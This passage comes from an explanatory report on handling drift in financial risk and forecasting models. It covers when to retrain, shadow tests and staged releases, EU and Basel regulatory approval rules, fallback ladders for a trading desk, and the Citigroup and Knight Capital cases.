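The shortage of data also lowers r in the cost rule. The old model's volatility is 50% too low. If losses are proportional to the typical error, retraining on ten days of data removes about 55% of them, and retraining on 60 days removes about 82%. With L = 100 and C = 20, the threshold for retraining falls from 36% after ten days to 24% after 60.

In *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues (2025) trained models only on data since the last detected break. This reduced a neural network's average error in forecasting an office building's electricity use by 44% compared with training on the whole history. They report larger gains on a "financial" dataset, but it consisted of artificial interest rates with breaks built in. Both datasets were hourly, so 60 days would supply 1,440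 observations, compared with the desk's 60. The bank also has to date the break correctly. If the desk's ten-day sample includes five extra days from before the break, its volatility estimate will be 13% too low on average.

A weighted mixture uses old data to make the new estimate less noisy. To minimise the squared error in the desk's variance, the bank should give the new data 74% of the weight after ten days and 94% after 60. At ten days this reduces the typical error by about 14% compared with using the new data alone. These weights assume that the bank knows how far volatility has risen, which it doesn't. The exponentially weighted average with a decay factor of 0.94 gives the ten new days only 46%. Mixing in calm data also underestimates risk, so even with the best weights, losses would exceed the average VaR estimate on nearly 2% of days.

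The bank could instead keep days from past crises in its sample permanently. Suppose it uses 250 calm days at 1% volatility and 250 crisis days at 2%. The volatility estimate is then 1.58%, which gives a VaR of $3.68 million. On the first day after volatility doubles, the chance of an exception is 3.3% instead of 12%, without retraining. But the desk can hold only $68 million of shares in calm markets, and if the next crisis brings 3% volatility, the estimate will still be far too low.

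Deciding when to retrain is harder for models with many inputs. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on prediction error with three parts: how badly the model's design fits, how little data it has, and how far the training data differ from current conditions. A longer training window reduces the error from scarce data but may include conditions that no longer apply. For a linear model, the bound on the scarce-data part is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of observations. After a shock, a bank may therefore do better to re-estimate a few parameters, such as the level of volatility, and wait for more data before retraining the full model.

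Capponi and colleagues tested this on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. During the three recessions in that period, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months did better in most industries than a random forest, a more flexible model, trained on all available history. Their method chooses the model and the training window together by comparing candidates in pairs on past data. Its out-of-sample R² (the share of variation explained, relative to a forecast of zero) was 0.049, which was 14% higher than with the best fixed window.

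The best window length differed between recessions. In 1990, medium and long windows did worse than a forecast of zero. In 2001, the best long window scored 0.117, close to the adaptive method's 0.125, and in 2008 the two were almost equal. Older data can therefore remain useful in a crisis. But the long windows contained many calm years, so these results don't directly test whether keeping data from past crises helps. The models also forecast returns, not risk.

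### When retraining is the wrong repair

A shock may pass before a new model is ready, or too soon afterwards for the model to recover its cost. Suppose a stale model costs the bank 5 a day, retraining takes five days and costs 20, and the turbulence lasts eight days. The new model can prevent at most three days' losses, or 15, so retraining loses money even if the bank is certain that volatility has doubled. Retraining may also do harm once the market is calm, because a model fitted to the turbulence would make the desk hold about half as many shares as it should.

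Katz argues that a bank needn't know in advance whether a shift will last, because the evidence fades if the shift reverses. That works when evidence builds slowly, but two bad days are enough to push the desk past its threshold. The bank therefore has to account for the likely duration of the change when it estimates L. If the turbulence will probably fade within days, L is small.

Corrupted data can also trigger a retraining that makes the model worse. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues warn that their drift test could wrongly flag a series as changed when it has many missing values, and they recommend monitoring missing data separately. Katz suggests fitting a small "shadow" model to recent data. If it does as badly as the deployed model, the fault may lie in the inputs or the pipeline. If it does much better, conditions have probably changed. This check can fail when the fault is consistent.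 If a feed halves every volatility reading, for example, the shadow model will learn to compensate and will look like an improvement. Comparing the feed with a second source is safer.

Sometimes the problem is the model's design, which retraining does little to fix. The desk's 500-day historical simulation already takes in new data every evening but is still slow to adjust, so running it more often would change nothing. In the cost rule, retraining such a model has a low r, the share of the loss that a repair removes. If retraining costs 20 and removes only 10% of a loss of 100, it is never worthwhile. A redesign that costs 60 but removes 90% of the loss is worthwhile once the probability of a lasting change exceeds 67%.

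## What must a retrained model pass before it replaces the old one?

A retrained model should beat the model in use on data that arrived after its training ended. It usually starts in a shadow test, where it makes forecasts but no decisions, then moves to a limited release in part of the business, and then to full use with the old model kept ready. These checks can stop a disastrous model, but they also delay good ones, and two studies from 2026 disagree on whether the protection is worth the delay. Banks and clearing houses may also need a regulator's approval, which adds to the delay.

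### Shadow test, limited release and rollback

Suppose a trading firm has retrained the model that forecasts a share's price five minutes ahead. In a shadow test, the firm feeds the same live prices to both models but trades only on the old model's forecasts. It scores both forecasts when the five minutes are over. Both models face the same market, so a turbulent afternoon hurts both scores, and its effect partly cancels out when the firm compares them. The firm should decide in advance how long the test will run and by what margin the new model must win. Otherwise, anyone keen to install the new model can extend the test until that model happens to be ahead.

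A shadow test doesn't reveal the effects of the new model's decisions. If the new model would have bought shares that the old one didn't buy, the firm can't know how far those orders would have moved the price. A lender never learns whether an applicant whom the old model rejected would have repaid. VaR models mostly avoid this problem, because the trading desk can compare any VaR forecast with the loss on the shares it held.

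A limited release, which software engineers call a canary release, fills some of this gap by letting the new model make a few real decisions. In the system that Sadeghian and colleagues built, the new model first handles a random fifth of cases until 300 outcomes have arrived. If its accuracy on those cases is no more than 3 percentage points below the old model's, it handles every case for another 600 outcomes while the old model runs in shadow.

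To stay in use, the new model must then outperform the old one. Only cases where exactly one of the two models was right count as evidence. Out of 100 such cases, the new model must be right in at least 55. This is a low bar, since a model no better than the old one would pass about one time in six.

The system rolls back to the old model if the new one falls more than 3 points behind, does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or receives inputs that look corrupted. It also rolls back if outcomes stop arriving, so that an unproven model can't stay in use by default. Disagreement with the old model isn't enough to trigger a rollback, because a good new model should often disagree with an outdated one after a real change in the market. A new model that keeps giving the same answer while the old one's answers vary is more suspicious, and the system can detect this without waiting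 for outcomes.

The firm also has to store more than the old model's parameters. Dutta copies the settings that scale the inputs, the queue of forecasts awaiting outcomes, and the state of the online updates. If a firm restored the old parameters but kept the new scaling, the old model would receive inputs on the wrong scale.

### A week's trial in crypto futures

Dutta's crypto-futures experiment used a shadow test but no limited release. About every four weeks, the system copied the model in use (the incumbent) and refitted the copy (the challenger). The two ran side by side for a week, and both kept learning as outcomes arrived. The challenger replaced the incumbent only if its average log loss was lower by at least 0.0001, or about 0.009% of the usual loss.

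The test covered 48 weeks, eight cryptocurrencies, two types of contract and three training runs for each. Of 528 challengers, 114 passed. Dutta compared this selective rule with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Reduction in log loss from the selective rule | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Install every challenger immediately | 0.147% | 0.114% to 0.175% |
| Wait a week, then install every challenger | 0.076% | 0.052% to 0.098% |
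| Never install a challenger, but let the incumbent keep learning | 0.043% | 0.030% to 0.055% |

The middle row isolates the value of the test, because both rules wait a week and only one uses the result. In the bottom row, the hardest comparison, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct outcome rises by less than 0.02 percentage points, from about 34.5%. The gain is about 1.3% of the model's advantage over giving all three outcomes equal chances. Dutta doesn't claim that it would produce a trading profit, which would depend on fees and the prices a trader could get.

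The gain was fairly regular, with the selective rule doing better than never replacing the incumbent in 38 of the 48 weeks. A one-week trial was an imperfect predictor of later performance. In the second half of the study, the model that won the trial also did better over the next three weeks in 74% of cases. Trials of two or three weeks gave similar overall results, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the exact length of the trial.

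A stronger argument for the test comes from an experiment with a different neural network, for which the refitting method worked badly. Its challengers did well on historical data held back to check them after training but failed on new data. A rule that installed every challenger immediately had a log loss of 12.65, compared with 1.07 for the incumbent and 1.10 for a guess of equal chances. The selective rule rejected 236 of 240 challengers and matched the incumbent almost exactly. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the test, because a firm would probably notice such a collapse and roll back, which the automatic rules in the experiment could not do. But it shows that good results on held-back data do not make a model safe to install.

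The test replayed historical data, and no model traded live. Dutta fixed the rule on earlier data before the test, which reduces the risk of a lucky choice. The intervals reflect variation between weeks in this one period and may not hold in another market. The replay also left out days on which more than 5% of the order-book readings were missing. If an exchange's data feed failed during a crash, the test would have skipped a day on which a bad replacement could do the most damage.

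### When staged release does more harm than good

Sadeghian and colleagues' system has five states: normal service, the two stages of limited release, and two kinds of pause after a rollback. It leaves normal service only if retraining passes three gates. A drift detector must have raised an alarm, at least 70% of the outcomes in the training window must have arrived, and accuracy must have fallen by at least 5 percentage points. If there is an alarm but either of the other gates fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the old model.

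The length of the pause in retraining depends on why the system rolled back. If the cause was corrupted data, the system blocks retraining until 200 clean cases have arrived in a row or 5,000 cases have passed. If the cause was a new model performing badly, the pause lasts 1,500 cases, except in emergencies.

The researchers ran the system on 13 data streams. Eight were real, covering subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays, weather and insects, and five were real streams with artificial changes added. They compared it with six simpler policies:

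- never retraining
- retraining at fixed intervals
- retraining after every alarm
- only sending alerts
- retraining after an alarm, followed by a staged release
- retraining after an alarm only if the expected gain exceeded the cost

Each policy earned one point for every correct prediction and paid for its retrainings, alerts and rollbacks.

The researchers had predicted that their system would beat the simpler policies in most settings, but it didn't. When a retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, retraining either at fixed intervals or after every alarm had the best score or tied for it on each of the 13 streams. The system beat retraining after every alarm on three streams and lost on eight, with no meaningful difference on the other two. The policy that weighed gain against cost beat the system on ten.

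Staged release was part of the problem. At the same retraining cost, removing it raised the score on 11 of 13 streams, by between 1% and 10% of all predictions, lowered it on one and left the other unchanged. Removing staged release also removed rollback, which the system can do only during a release, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Adding staged release to the simple alarm rule lowered the score on 11 streams. The release checks rejected many new models that would have been worth keeping.

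Rollback did not help with corrupted data either. The researchers added a subtle fault to the flight data that the system's input checks almost entirely missed. The system rolled back after the fault began in 22 of 30 runs, but it still got fewer predictions right than it would have by retraining after every alarm, a gap of about 5% of all predictions. This test may understate the value of rollback because the fault lasted until the end of the data. At a bank, a model fitted to the faulty inputs would have to work with clean ones again once an engineer fixed the feed.

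The system did better when retraining was expensive. On each of four streams, there was a range of retraining costs where it beat retraining at fixed intervals, after every alarm or never. On one stream, that range was from 41 to 1,013 times the cost of a wrong prediction. If retraining costs $1,000 and a wrong prediction costs $10, the ratio is 100, which is inside that range but below the ranges for the other three. Before a real change, the system also retrained only an eighth to a third as often as the simple alarm rule.

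The pauses helped in one stream, where corruption ended shortly before a real change. The system resumed retraining in time and reached 67% accuracy, compared with 62% for a version with a single fixed pause. But the researchers built that stream after an earlier test had found no benefit, so the result shows only that the pauses can help.

The two studies probably reached different conclusions because their existing models differed. Dutta's kept learning, so most challengers had little to add. Sadeghian and colleagues' models stayed fixed between retrainings, so after a change almost any replacement could be an improvement and every delay hurt performance. Their tests were also much smaller, with 300 or 600 outcomes compared with about 20,000 forecasts per contract in Dutta's weekly trial, so their decisions depended partly on luck. On the electricity data, the system's score typically varied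 by almost 3% of all predictions depending only on which cases the new model happened to receive.

A firm should test a replacement thoroughly while its current model still works, but a long test gives very little protection once that model has clearly failed.

### Releasing a model during a crisis

A week of five-minute forecasts provides thousands of outcomes, but the trading desk's VaR model gets only five. Suppose the old model assumes a daily volatility of 1% and the new one 2%. The desk scores both by log loss and installs the new model if it is ahead at the end of the test. With normal returns, the chances are:

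| Length of shadow test | New model wins if volatility is really 2% | New model wins if volatility is back at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trading day | 50% | 17% |
| 5 trading days | 80% | 10% |
| 10 trading days | 92% | 5% |
| 20 trading days | 98% | 1% |

After five days, the desk would still reject the right model one time in five. If volatility has doubled, there is a 48% chance that at least one day's loss in that period will exceed the old VaR. The desk could instead check the evidence daily and install the new model once the returns are 20 times as likely under it as under the old one. This ratio is an e-value, so even with daily checks, the chance of replacing a correct old model is at most 5%. Reaching 20 would take about seven trading days on average.

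A limited release can take even longer. The two stages that Sadeghian and colleagues used need about 2,100 cases, which takes 27 trading days for a model that makes 78 forecasts a day for one share. A firm that forecasts 100 shares would collect that many within hours, but the outcomes would largely reflect the same market moves and so provide less evidence.

The shock may also end before the test does, as the VIX spike of 5 November 2026 would have done. An emergency release therefore needs safeguards that don't depend on new outcomes. The bank can compare its price feed with a second source and replay the new model on past crises to catch gross errors. It can also limit the harm from a mistake by letting the new model raise VaR but not lower it. If the new model wrongly doubled the desk's VaR, the desk would have to sell $46 million of shares to stay under the cap and buy them back later.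 At 0.1% each way, this would cost $92,000, though trading usually costs more in a crisis.

The bank should also set an expiry date for the model, so it doesn't become permanent without a proper test, and someone with authority should approve its use. US guidance allows some urgent use before validation. The emergency exception in Sadeghian and colleagues' system is narrower. It permits another retraining after a failed release if accuracy has fallen severely, enough outcomes have arrived and the inputs are clean, but the new model must still go through both release stages.

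### Legal approval as a limit on speed

A clearing house in the European Union (EU) may need regulatory approval before it installs a better model, even after the model has passed the tests. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, describes three cases in its *Final Report Draft RTS (under Article 49(5) of EMIR) on the conditions* (2025). Significant changes need full validation by the authorities, and other changes qualify for a faster procedure. A clearing house needs no new approval if it only updates parameters using a method that the authorities have already validated.

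The faster procedure takes up to 12 working days. ESMA's text of the rule allows two days to acknowledge the application and ten more for ESMA and the national authority to decide. That is quick for a planned redesign but slow in a market shock.

Suppose a clearing house uses a validated method that re-estimates volatility every evening. When volatility doubles, it can raise margins the next day without seeking approval. But it has to apply for approval to shorten its estimation window from 500 days to 60, unless the validated method allows this. A change can count as significant if it alters the structure of the margin model or moves total margin by a large amount in either direction, so a clearing house that needs a large correction is more likely to face the slower procedure.

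Clearing houses complained during ESMA's consultation that the proposed thresholds were too low and would class most changes as significant. ISDA (2025), the derivatives industry's trade association, asked for more information on the reasoning behind them. Low thresholds catch more mistakes before they affect members' collateral, but they also delay fixes to known faults. A clearing house can avoid part of this conflict by including its response to a shock in the method it submits for approval. If the validated method already states when the window shortens, using that rule should not require another application.

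The EU now also requires firms that trade derivatives directly with each other, without a clearing house, to obtain permission before using their own model to calculate initial margin. In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, proposed details of the process, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on draft guidelines and RTS on initial margin model authorisation* (2026). The law firm reports that the EBA would phase in its application requirements over 18 months. The EBA's proposed methods for assessing models would apply only to groups with more than €750 billion of such derivatives by face value.

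When many firms rely on the same standard model, the EBA must validate the model before the national authority can authorise a firm to use it. This spares each authority from examining the same mathematics, but firms may have to wait for two decisions in sequence.

### Citigroup's unapproved model

A bank that doesn't control where it uses a model can understate its risk. In November 2026, media reported that Citigroup's UK trading unit had understated its risk-weighted assets by about $35 billion. This measure counts riskier assets more heavily and determines how much capital a bank must hold. Unnamed sources in *Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, said the unit had used an internal model for types of trades that regulators hadn't approved it for. When the bank applied a standard model to those trades,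 its risk-weighted assets rose sharply.

Citigroup confirmed only part of this. It told Reuters that it had found and resolved an "internal capital modelling issue" at a European trading subsidiary in the summer. It said the subsidiary had met its minimum capital requirements throughout, and that the bank had injected capital to restore the buffers above them.

The error was about 3% of the whole group's risk-weighted assets but a much larger share of the unit's. The Hungarian news site Portfolio put the unit's total at $155 billion at the end of 2025, which would make the understatement about 23% of the reported figure. An employee revealed the error, and the injection was $3 billion, according to Világgazdaság's *Itt az évtized botránya?* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The $3 billion is plausible because it is 8.6% of the missing $35 billion, close to the basic international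 capital requirement of 8%.

These reports give no sign of model drift. The model may have been as accurate as when the bank built it, and its lower risk figure doesn't prove it was wrong, because internal models often give lower figures than standard ones. A shadow test could have compared its forecasts with actual losses but would not have checked whether the bank had permission to use it. To check permission, the bank needs a register of the trades that each approval covers, and a control that stops the system from applying the model to other trades. The same control matters after retraining, because a bank may be free to update a model's parameters but not to extend the model to a new type of trade.

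## What should the system do while its model cannot be trusted?

A system can respond to a doubtful model in four ways, from mildest to most severe: add a safety margin to the model's output, switch to a simpler model, restrict the system's actions, or stop the system. None is safe in every case. A simpler model can understate risk by more than the one it replaces, and stopping a system that hedges can leave the bank with growing losses. The bank should set the triggers for each response, and the conditions for returning to normal, while markets are calm.

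### A ladder for the trading desk

The trading desk holds $100 million of shares and must keep its 99% VaR under $2.5 million. At 1% volatility it could hold up to $107 million. Once volatility doubles, only $54 million fits under the cap. A ladder of fallback rules could take the desk there in stages:

| Step | Trigger | Action | Most the desk may hold | Condition for moving down a step | Trading cost of a false alarm |
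|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety margin | CUSUM reaches 3 | Multiply the model's VaR by 1.25 | $86m | Volatility below 1.3% over 20 trading days | $28,000 |
| 2. Simpler model | CUSUM reaches 5 | Assume a volatility of 2% | $54m | Volatility below 1.3% over 20 trading days | $92,000 |
| 3. Restriction | A daily loss above $2.5m while on step 2 | Allow sales but no purchases | $27m | 20 trading days with no loss above $1.25m | $146,000 |
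| 4. Stop | Price feed fails, or the day's loss reaches $5m | Cancel all orders and send no more | Whatever it holds at the time | Staff find and fix the fault | No trades, but nobody is managing the risk |

The costs are for a desk that starts with $100 million of shares, sells down to the new limit and later buys the shares back, paying 0.1% each way.

The safety margin costs little, but it raises VaR only to $2.91 million, when the correct figure after the doubling is $4.65 million. CUSUM usually rises from 3 to 5 within a few days of a doubling, so the margin mainly spreads the selling over a longer period.

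The simpler model on step 2 is a fixed volatility figure, so a few odd days of returns can't distort it. But it can also be wrong. If volatility is really 1.2%, the fixed figure is 67% too high, while the original model is 17% too low. The fixed figure is more accurate than the original model only when true volatility is above 1.5%. If volatility rises to 3%, the true VaR of $54 million of shares is $3.75 million, which is 50% above the cap. The system should therefore use whichever of the two models gives the higher VaR.

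A loss above $2.5 million on step 2 suggests that even the cautious volatility assumption is too low, because such a loss has a 1% chance each day if volatility is 2% and a 6% chance if it is 3%. After such a loss, the desk halves its limit and lets the program only sell. When a bank must use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve similarly suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

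A false alarm also costs the desk the returns on the shares it sold. If the desk normally earns 5% a year on its shares after funding costs, holding $46 million less for 20 trading days costs it another $184,000, twice the trading cost of step 2. With the fat-tailed returns considered earlier, a threshold of 5 gives more than one false alarm a year. A bank that finds this too expensive can sell index futures instead of the shares, because a futures sale usually costs less to reverse.

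### How to avoid switching back and forth

The desk needs a stricter test for leaving a fallback step than for staying off it in the first place. With a single threshold of 1.5%, it would cut its holding to $54 million whenever the exponentially weighted estimate of volatility rose above the threshold, and go back to $100 million whenever the estimate fell below it. If true volatility settled near 1.5%, chance alone would push the estimate above the threshold about 12 times a year. The desk would sell and rebuy $46 million of shares each time, at a total cost of about $1.1 million a year.

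The ladder prevents most of this switching with a minimum stay and a lower volatility threshold for return. On steps 1 and 2, the desk checks every 20 trading days whether volatility over those days was below 1.3%. The desk has a 97% chance of passing if volatility is back at 1%, and about a 1% chance if it is still 2%. At 1.5% the chance is 22%, so the desk would typically stay on the step for about 90 days. CUSUM would then take about 24 days to raise another alarm, which limits the switching to about twice a year.

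The desk also moves down only one step at a time, so if it moves down from step 2 by mistake, its limit becomes $86 million, not $107 million.

If volatility stays at 2%, the desk will almost never pass the check, so it will usually stay on the ladder until a retrained model passes its tests and takes over. The switch will then barely change the desk's limit, because a correct model also sets it at about $54 million.

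### Stressed calibration and overlays

A bank can build a safety margin into its model in advance. The Basel Committee's capital rules do this with stressed calibration, which estimates expected shortfall (ES) from the worst 12 months for the bank's current portfolio in a history going back at least to 2007. Some of the prices and rates that a bank trades today have no data from that far back, so the bank uses a reduced set of risk factors for the stressed year and scales up the result:

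ES for capital = ES(reduced set, stressed year) × ES(full set, today) / ES(reduced set, today)

The ratio of the full model's current figure to the reduced model's can't fall below 1. Suppose the desk's full model gives a one-day expected shortfall of $2.34 million today, and the reduced model gives $2.20 million today and $4.40 million in the stressed year. The capital figure is $4.40 million multiplied by 2.34/2.20, or $4.68 million, which is what the desk would need at a volatility of 2%. When volatility does double, both current figures double too, so their ratio and the requirement stay the same, and the bank needs no trigger and can't react too late.

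Setting capital from a stressed year makes the bank hold twice as much as it needs in calm markets. The method also fails if the next crisis is worse than that year or affects risk factors that barely moved then. It protects only capital, so if the bank sets the desk's trading limit from current returns, the limit will still be out of date on the first morning of a crisis.

An overlay is an adjustment that staff make to a model's output, usually because they know something that isn't in the model's data. Banks often use overlays on models of credit losses, where outcomes take too long to arrive. Suppose a lender has $1 billion of loans. Its model predicts that 2% of them will default within a year, and the lender loses 40% of the value of each defaulted loan, so it sets aside $8 million.

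Now borrowers with $200 million of those loans get payment holidays, as many did during the pandemic. Their payment records stay clean, so the model still predicts 2%. Staff expect 6%, so they add an overlay of $200 million × 4% × 40%, or $3.2 million.

When the holidays end, missed payments appear in the data and the model raises its forecast for these loans to 5%. The lender should then cut the overlay to $0.8 million to avoid counting the same risk twice. An overlay therefore needs an expiry date and a note of which missing information it compensates for.

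A false alarm costs the lender less than it costs the trading desk. The lender reports $3.2 million less profit this year and gets the money back later if the defaults don't come, though it may have turned away good customers in the meantime. The main weakness is that nobody can check the judgement for months, so managers can use overlays to smooth profits. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests that comparing a vendor's model with actual outcomes can help support an adjustment.

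### How the Basel rules move a desk to a standard formula

Under the Basel market-risk rules, a bank may use its internal model to calculate a trading desk's capital only while the desk passes two tests, a backtest and a profit-and-loss attribution test. If the desk fails either, the bank must use the standardised approach, a formula with risk weights that regulators set. Banks must run both tests every quarter.

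Under Basel Committee on Banking Supervision rules, a trading desk must switch to the standard formula for calculating capital if it has more than 12 exceptions against 99% VaR or more than 30 against 97.5% VaR over the latest 12 months. These limits are far more lenient than the bank-wide traffic-light test, which raises the capital multiplier at five exceptions. A correct model has about two chances in a million of exceeding 12 exceptions in a year, but a model whose 99% VaR is exceeded on 5% of days, five times the intended rate, still stays within that limit about half the time.

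The desk in the running example would probably never trigger this rule, because the test is better at catching a model that stays wrong than one that adjusts slowly. If the desk's VaR stayed at $2.33 million after volatility doubled, the 13th exception would come after 106 trading days on average. But the rules require the desk to base VaR on the latest 12 months with equal weights, so its VaR would slowly rise. With historical simulation, the desk would have only about eight or nine exceptions in the first year.

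A day when the bank can't produce a VaR figure also counts as an exception, so switching off a faulty model for 13 days without a replacement is enough to fail the test.

The attribution test checks whether the risk model prices the desk's positions in the same way as the traders' own systems. Each day the bank takes the previous evening's positions and calculates the profit or loss from that day's market moves, once with each system. It compares 250 days of results in two ways:

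| Measure | Green zone | Amber zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (agreement in how the days rank) | above 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.80 | below 0.70 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions | below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.12 | above 0.12 |

A desk is green if both measures are green, red if either is red, and amber otherwise. A red desk moves to the formula. An amber desk keeps its model but incurs a capital surcharge.

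The test can detect a missing risk factor, for example when a model treats every company's bonds as if they moved with a single index. It can't detect a jump in volatility, because both systems receive the same market moves. When volatility doubles, both sets of profits and losses double and still agree.

The test can also fail a desk whose model is sound. Suppose a desk's daily profit or loss has a standard deviation of $1 million, and small differences in data and timing between the systems add noise of $0.2 million to the risk model's figure. The rank correlation between the two figures is 0.98. If the desk hedges away 80% of its risk but the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.69 and the desk falls into the red zone, even though its model is no worse.

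A desk can return to its model only once it is in the green zone and has met the backtest limits over the past 12 months. A desk removed for a correlation just below 0.70 can't return when the correlation reaches 0.71, so the rule guards against rapid switching, as the desk's ladder does.

Under these rules, one desk's failure can force other desks to stop using models that still work. A bank may use internal models only if the desks that qualify for them account for at least 10% of its total market-risk capital. If three such desks together account for 15% and one with 6% fails, the other two account for only 9% and must move to the formula as well.

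If a major regime shift causes accurate models at several banks to fail at the same time, supervisors may let trading desks keep their models, provided the banks adapt them to the new conditions as quickly as practicable. The Basel Committee reserves this exception for "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances", so a bank can't count on it when planning its fallback.

The rules also limit how a bank may make its VaR respond faster to changes in volatility. It can't rescale past returns to current volatility if that effectively shortens the observation period. It may scale up the volatility of selected risk factors after a recent stress, but only if it notifies the supervisor first.

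### Adoption in the EU, the UK and the US

All three jurisdictions have delayed the move to the formula or plan to weaken it at first:

| Jurisdiction | Start of the internal-model rules | Effect of failing the attribution test |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 January 2027 | None on capital until the end of 2029, under an act adopted in June 2026 |
| UK | 1 January 2028 | None for the first year; regulators propose three years |
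| US | No date yet | No automatic effect for three years, under the March 2026 proposal |

The EU's relief comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). It explains that several desks have struggled to pass the attribution test even where the failures "may not necessarily be linked to model deficiencies". The Commission lists no similar relief for the backtest. The changes do let banks calculate their internal-model requirement weekly instead of daily, so a jump in volatility could take several days longer to affect the capital figure.

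The relief applies only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend to six, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the act was still under scrutiny in August 2026. Permanent changes may follow. Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* that participants at a mid-October workshop discussed changes to the attribution test.

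UK banks can keep their existing model permissions during 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). The Bank of England wants to monitor the attribution test for three years to gather enough data to check the thresholds before the test affects capital.

Under the US proposal, a desk that failed the backtest in a quarterly review would move to the formula as soon as regulators completed that review (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The desk could return after passing both tests. In November the Federal Reserve told a court that the rules were still pending (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026). On 1 December its vice chair for supervision said she expected to finalise them soon (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

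For many desks, the fallback will already be the normal method. The Commission describes the worldwide use of internal models for market risk as "very limited". *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the June relief has done little to encourage their use in Europe.

### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone looks at a report, so its safeguards have to act on each order. The EU's standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires firms to check every order before sending it. The checks include a price collar, which blocks orders too far from a reference price, and limits on each order's value and number of shares and on the number of messages sent. Firms must also count a strategy's repeated executions. After a set number, the system switches the strategy off until a designated member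 of staff turns it back on.

RTS 6 also requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. This stops further trades but doesn't reverse earlier ones.

The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look wrong in price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker, not the customer who sends the orders, must control these checks.

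These limits can become outdated too. Suppose a firm blocks any order priced more than 3% from the previous day's close. At 1% daily volatility, a share closes outside that range on about 1 day in 370. At 2%, it does so on about 1 day in 7, and the limit will start to reject sensible orders, including those that would reduce risk. A limit on the number of shares instead becomes too loose as volatility rises. A firm therefore has to review both kinds of limit after a regime change, even if its forecasting model adapts by itself.

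### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment because it had no working automatic stop. Model drift was not the cause, but the missing safeguards would have mattered just as much with a drifted model. The SEC described the events in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was installing new code for its order router on eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and had not retested the function.

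When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Knight had several chances to prevent this or cut it short. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the system that sent the orders. Positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have blocked further orders almost at once. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped them after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million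 if losses grew in proportion to positions.

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This rolled those servers back to a version that was unsafe with the new flag, so the old function started on them as well. A firm that relies on rollback needs to test the old version under current conditions, and it should be able to stop all orders while staff look for the cause.

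The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the market access rule.

### When the fallback is worse than the model

Knight's losses continued after the orders stopped because the firm still had $6.65 billion of positions to close. A stop limits new risk, so it is a good choice for a malfunctioning trading program, but stopping a system whose trades reduce risk can let risk grow.

Suppose a desk has sold one-month call options on $100 million of shares, at the current price. The buyers profit if the shares rise, so the desk protects itself by holding $51 million of the shares. If the market falls 3%, the options become less likely to pay out, and the hedging system should sell about half of the shares. A further 3% fall then costs the desk about $0.26 million. If someone has stopped the system in between, the desk still has all its shares, and the same fall costs about $1 million. (Both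 figures use the standard Black–Scholes option formula with a volatility of 1% a day, and ignore the passage of time.)

A better rule for this desk is to stop selling options but keep hedging with a simple formula, even one based on an imprecise volatility estimate. RTS 6 allows this because it requires a firm to be able to cancel selected orders as well as all of them. But the firm has to label its hedging orders in advance, or the kill switch will cancel them along with the rest.

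The Basel formula can also be a weaker safeguard than the model it replaces. Suppose the trading desk's $100 million of shares track a broad index of large companies in advanced economies. The formula gives such an index a fixed weight of 15%, so the desk needs $15 million of capital regardless of volatility, plus a separate charge for defaults. An internal model calibrated to a stressed year with 2% volatility would require about $22 million (a ten-day expected shortfall of $14.8 million times the minimum multiplier of 1.5). Failing the test would therefore cut the desk's required capital by about a third, before the default charge.

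The Bank of England says the standardised approach typically requires more capital than internal models, and Simpson Thacher expects the same in the US because regulators chose cautious weights and correlations. This is plausible for a desk with many partly offsetting positions, since the formula gives less credit for hedges, but it may not hold for a desk with one large bet.

Published tests of fallback rules in live markets are hard to find, and the closest comparisons come from forecasting studies. Capponi and colleagues' linear model did well during recessions, which favours a simple fallback. Dutta's crypto-futures data are more mixed. For the neural network that refitted badly, guessing equal chances would have been much better than using the faulty replacements but slightly worse than keeping the existing model.

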